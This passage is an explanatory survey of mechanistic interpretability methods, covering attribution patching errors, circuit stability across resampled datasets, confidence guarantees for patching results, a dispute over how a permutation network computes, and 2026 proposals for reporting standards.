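In the example, the gradients at a = 7.2, 5.6, 4, 2.4 and 0.8 average 0.062, which gives an estimated effect of −0.50, correct to two decimal places. The most common version of this method moves the network's input in steps, while another moves the activations directly.

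Attribution patching can also exaggerate effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated with exact effects for individual connections and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the exact effects.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons gradient estimates can miss a component's role. One is saturated attention, which it handles by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. The other is a near-cancellation between large positive and negative effects, which it disrupts by randomly dropping parts of the gradient in the backward pass. The experimenter can then set aside the components with large estimates and patch random groups of the others, which gives a statistical limit on the size of any role the method has still missed.

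A few components may cause most of the error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of it in GPT-2, so patching a handful exactly can be worthwhile. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates the main part of the error from the score's curvature, and uses the result to flag and correct unreliable estimates. However, curvature measured only at the clean activation would not fix the estimate in the saturated example. The curve is nearly flat there, so the correction would move the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.013.

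### When attention scores compensate

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) showed that gradients can also vanish because of self-repair inside a single attention head. A head gives each token a raw attention score, and the softmax function then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the head copies the values 1, 1 and 0 from them, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its weight to the other token, and the output is still 1. Removing both leaves only the third token, and the output falls to 0.

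The gradient of the output z with respect to the raw score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (sum over other tokens k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ))

where s is a token's weight and g is how strongly the output responds to that weight. For the first token, this is 0.5 × (0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)) = 0. Exact patching of one score at a time would miss its role too. Edin and colleagues found cases like this in every input they tested, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

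A correction used in a method called GIM changes only the backward pass. It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. At the chosen temperature, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token, which has a different value, then affects the gradient more, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

GIM also holds the LayerNorm divisor fixed and halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if x = 3, setting x to zero reduces the product of 4x and 5x from 180 to 0. Without halving, the gradient estimate of this change is 360 because it counts the effect of x once through each factor.

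On the *MIB* benchmark, GIM had an average performance ratio of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients over the inputs, but the two methods were about equal on the circuit–model distance. GIM estimates a different quantity from ordinary patching, because it approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. It assumes that interacting scores always change together, which Edin and colleagues themselves call naive.

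### Circuits from 100 resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much sampling and approximation change the final circuit. They studied the indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version.

In one study, researchers measured the exact effect of noising each connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Across individual inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They concluded that such variable scores make it hard to identify a stable circuit from a limited sample.

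This spread is between single inputs, though, and averaging reduces it. Even when the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent inputs brings the standard error down to about 3% of the mean. Selecting a circuit from the scores is probably a larger problem, because if many connections score near the cut-off, small changes will move some into the circuit and others out. Averaging can't remove an error that attribution patching makes in the same direction on every input.

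Méloux and colleagues then made 100 bootstrap datasets for each task and used integrated gradients to search for a circuit with each dataset. The error in the table is the share of inputs on which a circuit's answer differed from the full network's.

| Task | Model | Average Jaccard index | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11 |
| Indirect objects | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 66 |
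| Indirect objects | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 69 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 21 |
| Greater-than | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 21 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 75 |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one row reaches that, and in that row the standard settings gave a circuit with a single connection. Four of the Llama rows are also weak evidence about circuits in general, because those circuits disagreed with the network on most inputs. The greater-than rows are more worrying, because those circuits were fairly accurate but still overlapped little.

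Newly generated datasets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap did, with an average index of 0.79. The error for indirect objects in Llama 3.2 1B also fell, from 66% to 15%. The bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset, so the two should have given similar results. The experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling, so the bootstrap figures may overstate how much the choice of prompts matters.

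Settings can matter even more than data. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, summed scores and mean ablation gave a circuit with 28 connections, while median scores and patching with corrupted inputs gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were 19% and 20%. Replacing mean ablation with corrupted-input patching while still summing scores gave a circuit of 16 connections, all among the original 28, so nearly all of the mismatch came from using the median.

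Even so, the circuits were far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once when finding circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, and a few connections appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

### A better estimator and separate templates

Two papers from June 2026 offer different explanations for this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, blame part of it on integrated gradients, which give every step between the inputs equal weight even if the activation hardly moves in some of them. In a simplified version of their counterexample, the input moves in three steps:

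| Step | Change in the component's activation | Gradient | Real change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The component's real effect is 2/3. Integrated gradients multiply the total change in the activation, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, which gives 10/9. This score would therefore rank the component above one whose real effect and score are both 1. Conductance, which the paper uses instead, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, which gives 2/3.

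Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that conductance ranks components correctly when the score is a sum of separate contributions. To test its stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, and compared the four resulting circuits. They did this separately for each template, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The circuits found with conductance overlapped with each other at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more. The conductance circuits were not consistently more faithful, perhaps because contributions in a real network interact.

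The paper attributes another part of the variation to mixing templates. The researchers found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap. An average over both groups depends on how many prompts come from each. In one example, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones, whereas the circuit gave singular verbs 0.22 more.

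They infer that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. The low overlap alone doesn't establish this, because two circuits can differ in their connections and still do the same calculation. The failed transfer is better evidence, but it comes from only one pair of prompts.

### Different circuits with one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested transfer more thoroughly, on a task where the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control set with a natural mix. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

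Circuits from different token-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Much of the variation came from the search itself, since repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits.

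Such a negative result could mean that the tests can't detect real differences. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests then detected the difference. For the main task, the transfer test could reliably detect an advantage of about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, so it may have missed smaller ones.

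The result also depends on keeping only the connections in the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which could make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

The two papers are compatible because changing how common the tokens are doesn't change the structure of the copying task, while changing a sentence template can move the relevant words and alter the grammar. A low Jaccard index shows that two circuits share few connections, but researchers have to run each circuit on the other's prompts to find out whether they also work differently.

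### Intervals and corrections for many tests

For a score that always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval of

average ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the permitted chance that the interval misses the true average. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 independent prompt pairs, the margin is 0.030.

Testing many components produces false alarms, as in the dead salmon experiment. If 144 heads had no effect, about seven would still appear to matter at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability, δ, by the number of tests. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) applies it to 12 comparisons by taking the 0.21st and 99.79th percentiles of 10,000 bootstrap resamples, instead of the usual 2.5th and 97.5th. For all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, this approach would need more than a million resamples to put even one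 beyond each limit. With Hoeffding's formula, the correction widens the margin of error from 0.030 to 0.047 for 144 heads and to 0.059 for all the connections. The increase is modest, but many individual connections have effects too small to detect with such a margin.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) bounds the effect of changes to the dataset. It repeats the circuit search on many randomly reduced versions of the data, keeps the components that appear often enough, and leaves borderline ones undecided. The resulting circuit is guaranteed to survive a limited number of edits to the dataset. On 100 classes of images, the circuits from 40 repetitions of the procedure had an average overlap of 0.973. But the repetitions differed only in their random reductions, so this figure doesn't measure how the circuit would vary with a new set of images.

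### Guarantees that survive adding more tests

Hoeffding's interval is valid only if the experimenter fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts confidence sequences to interpretability. These are series of intervals that all contain the true average with a probability of at least 1 − δ, however often the experimenter checks. The simplest version divides the permitted error among all possible sample sizes:

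δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These amounts add up to δ. At 2,000 pairs, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

A version based on betting gives a much smaller margin when the scores vary little. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the results arrive. If the value is right, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the method rules out any value for which the gambler reaches 20. In tests on GPT-2 small, this reduced the margin at 2,000 pairs to about 0.005.

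In those tests, Asiaee restored the clean activations of groups of heads from the indirect object circuit. The table shows how many prompt pairs the betting method needed to establish a minimum recovery.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Pairs needed for at least 0.90 | Pairs needed for at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

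The simpler method needed 1,875 pairs to establish 0.90 for the 13 heads, and couldn't do so for the three heads within 2,000.

Experimenters can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then weight the results so that the average still reflects the original mix of interventions. In experiments on a small image classifier, this usually took longer than random sampling to confirm a high score, so it is more useful for finding failures than for saving time.

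The guarantee covers the average of the chosen score, and Asiaee stresses that it doesn't show whether the score measures the right thing. For example, a certified recovery of 0.95 for the three heads in the table, the name movers, doesn't mean that they can do the task without the earlier heads. The score also counts any recovery above 1 as 1, which hides patches that overshoot.

Results also depend on the interventions. Asiaee compared the original image classifier with a compressed version while swapping internal values between images. The two networks agreed on 98% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 56% when the chance was 50%. The method can give a valid interval for either figure, but the experimenter has to decide which kind of intervention matters for the claim.

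Finally, the guarantee assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the population the claim is about. If someone writes 15 templates by hand and fills them with random names, the interval applies only to prompts from those templates, however many names are used.

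## Standards proposed for reporting and auditing

Researchers currently choose which checks to run and report. Three position papers from 2026 argue for common standards. Lan and colleagues begin theirs with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network.

### Two explanations of one network

The network receives two permutations (reorderings) of five items and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 possible answers. The network has one hidden layer, where each neuron adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, replaces a negative sum with zero (a function called ReLU), and uses the result to adjust the scores of the possible answers.

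Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each possible answer c by

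tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This score is highest when c is the right answer. Scores calculated from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the ρ(ab) part of the more important one from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

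Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded instead that the neurons track where single items go. Suppose a neuron tests whether an item moves from fifth place to first. The first permutation moves the item from fifth place to an intermediate place, and the neuron receives a number for that place. The second permutation moves an item from some place to first, and the neuron receives minus the number for that place. If the two places are the same, the numbers cancel. A positive sum means that the item did not move from fifth place to first, so the neuron makes answers without that move more likely. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. The permutations that make a particular move form a set called a coset, and knowing which of the 25 possible moves occurred identifies the answer.

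The two teams used the same task and architecture but looked for different patterns. Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the weights and activations lay along directions predicted by representations. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of the permutation group for the one whose cosets best grouped each neuron's values. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence also fitted their own account. For example, the number of cosets that two permutations share correlates with the score in the formula above, so the logits would look similar under both accounts.

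### The evidence that reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described single neurons correctly. The matrices of one four-dimensional representation rearrange five evenly spaced points on a sphere, just as the permutations rearrange five items. Each neuron's weights depend on a pair of these points, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. The weights come from the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and are also constant on cosets, because many permutations send a given point to the same place.

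The new account explains how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier account did. It also explains why networks learn this representation more often than another with four dimensions. The other representation needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 pairs.

Wu and colleagues then tested Stander's evidence with a kind of null control. They repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, where the total starts again from zero at 53. The coset account can't apply to these networks because 53 is prime, so the group has no subgroups that could provide useful cosets.

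| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations (%) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100 | 99.69 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |

The results are nearly the same, so these interventions provide little evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues had considered the last one, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, especially telling because it reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain the reduction more simply. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel out across the neurons, so using |x| instead roughly doubles the activations. This makes a network that is already accurate more confident, which lowers its loss.

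Their positive evidence is a guarantee of accuracy. A program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it compares two numbers:

margin of the right answer in the idealised network > largest possible difference between the two networks' scores

If this holds, the real network must also give the right answer. A false explanation can't raise the guarantee above the network's real accuracy. It usually makes the difference too large to prove anything.

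The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them, and the matrix account didn't yield a useful guarantee because it leaves the multiplication step unexplained.

This is strong evidence for the new explanation in about half of the networks. In many of the others, Wu and colleagues found departures from it, such as missing pairs of points. A poor guarantee is weaker evidence against an explanation, and they acknowledge that their program for the coset account may have been too pessimistic. The method would also be hard to apply to GPT-2 small, because the program has to consider every pair of inputs and nobody can list every sentence.

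Lan and colleagues say the two original studies could not be compared because of their methods. The larger problem seems to be that some of the main tests would have given the same results if a different explanation were true.

### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want review to continue after publication. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and objections to individual plots, which are now scattered across forums and social media. The community would turn the most useful points into guidelines and revise them as evidence changes. Software would also record which assumptions and results each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following claims that depend on it.

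Their draft procedure for auditing activation patching has ten steps. The auditors define the hypothesis, collect the code, prompts and random seeds, check the corrupted inputs and the metric, reproduce some of the results, and repeat them with other reasonable choices. In an invented example, a hospital wants to rely on a study of how a model recognises heart attacks. The study passes every check until the auditors change the metric from the probability of "urgent" to a logit difference. Several supposedly important components then have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the study's central claim.

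Another of their guidelines, to test methods on null baselines, could have exposed the weakness in Stander's interventions. It wouldn't have produced the better explanation, which took new research. The platform is still a proposal and has no community of users, so there is no evidence yet that it would catch errors sooner than the present system.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions that justify moving from a measurement to a claim about causes. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components include every route by which the cause acts, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. A large patching effect doesn't test the second assumption, because the effect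 may have come through a dormant route.

They borrow the idea from economics, where authors normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate so that others can dispute them. Under their proposal, a paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
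4. test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

One coder examined ten papers chosen from different areas of interpretability to show the need for this. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five supported a causal claim with a score such as faithfulness without separating the score from the assumptions, and three more did so partially.

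Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. Again, neither coder found a section on assumptions, but they couldn't have found one in the main text, so this result adds almost nothing to the first. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu argue that this supports their case, because clear statements would be easy to recognise. The low agreement may equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts don't contain enough information. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is.

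### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ask authors to compare the strength of each claim with what their method can establish, using the three-rung ladder of correlation, intervention and counterfactual. Their checklist has seven items: the exact quantity measured, the method's rung, the claim's rung, whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's, the alternatives not ruled out, the conditions varied, and the limits of the conclusion. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, the authors should run stronger experiments or weaken the wording.

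This is the easiest of the three proposals to adopt, because a single author can do it in an afternoon. But assigning claims to rungs is partly subjective. In the pilot study that found roughly half of 186 claims to be worded more strongly than their evidence supported, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the original classifications under human oversight. Seven models then repeated the work with fixed instructions, and the share of claims classified as too strong ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 42% as too strong this time, compared with 54% originally.

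The paper's pilot instructions put "encodes" on the highest rung, but its checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. Authors should therefore define such verbs rather than leave readers to guess how strong a claim is meant.

Joshi and colleagues also give examples of wording that fits the evidence. One is a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes that monitor a model in production. It reports how well the probes perform and that they can fail to generalise, without claiming to explain what the model computes.

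### Objections to common standards

A checklist can make weak work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that guidelines should be only one part of an evaluation, since a study can pass every listed test and fail an unlisted one. Lin and Liu expect some authors to write boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could really be false. But they also offer templates for authors to copy, which may encourage boilerplate.

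Another worry is that requirements will slow exploratory work. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and that the community should drop any it can't justify. Joshi and colleagues say their checklist shouldn't be a barrier to publication, and that a narrow claim with clear limits is more useful than a broad one without them. Lin and Liu would exempt papers that make no causal claims. This exemption is reasonable, but some authors may remove the word "causal" and still leave readers with the impression that their claims are causal.

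Neel Nanda and others have argued for judging interpretability by performance on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on such tasks is informative only if it carries over to the situation people care about, and that someone has to explain why it should. Deception probes that fail on new data illustrate this problem. For a method with a narrow use, though, repeated tests under the conditions of that use may matter more than a complete causal account.

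It may also be too early to set standards, because methods are changing quickly. Lan and colleagues think general methods such as patching will last, and that starting now will at least reveal where researchers disagree. They acknowledge that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced standard. Lin and Liu recommend adding their requirements to the existing submission checklists of the main machine-learning conferences, which would enforce them more directly than a new platform would.

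### What a report on head 9.9 would have to state

Lin and Liu apply their proposal to the original indirect object paper by Wang and colleagues. They say it should have stated the assumptions that the circuit includes every route for the task, that patching activates no parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel routes, but that concern was published a year after the indirect object paper. Wang and colleagues did report that their circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. A numbered list of assumptions would have made this failure harder for later readers to overlook.

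The same approach works for a claim about a single component, such as the claim that head 9.9 moves the name. Joshi and colleagues put almost the same wording, "moves names", on their highest rung, above what patching alone can establish. A report that combined the three proposals would have to cover the following points.

| Item | What the report would state |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the claim | "Moves" means that the head attends to the right name and copies it to the end of the sentence |
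| Quantity measured | The average change in logit difference, with the prompts, the replacement value and the direction of patching |
| Evidence for copying | The head's attention to each name, and which tokens its output promotes |
| Assumptions | The patch acts through the network's normal route, and the score reflects the choice of name instead of general damage |
| Tests of the assumptions | A check for off-distribution activations, and the two names' logits reported separately |
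| Compensation | The effect of ablating the head together with possible backups, compared with ablating other heads |
| Specificity | The effect of the same ablation on other tasks |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval that allows for shared templates, and results with other templates and replacement values |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The head may copy whichever name it attends to, while earlier heads do the choosing |
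| Evidence that would count against the claim | The head attends to the right name, but its output promotes other names just as much |
| Scope | GPT-2 small, on English sentences like those tested |
| Dependencies | The code, the random seeds, and the earlier findings about the S-inhibition heads |

The abstract could then state that, on these prompts, head 9.9 attends mainly to the correct name and promotes it. It could also give the head's denoising and noising effects, which differ widely. An author can still use "moves the name" as shorthand for that result if the paper defines it that way.
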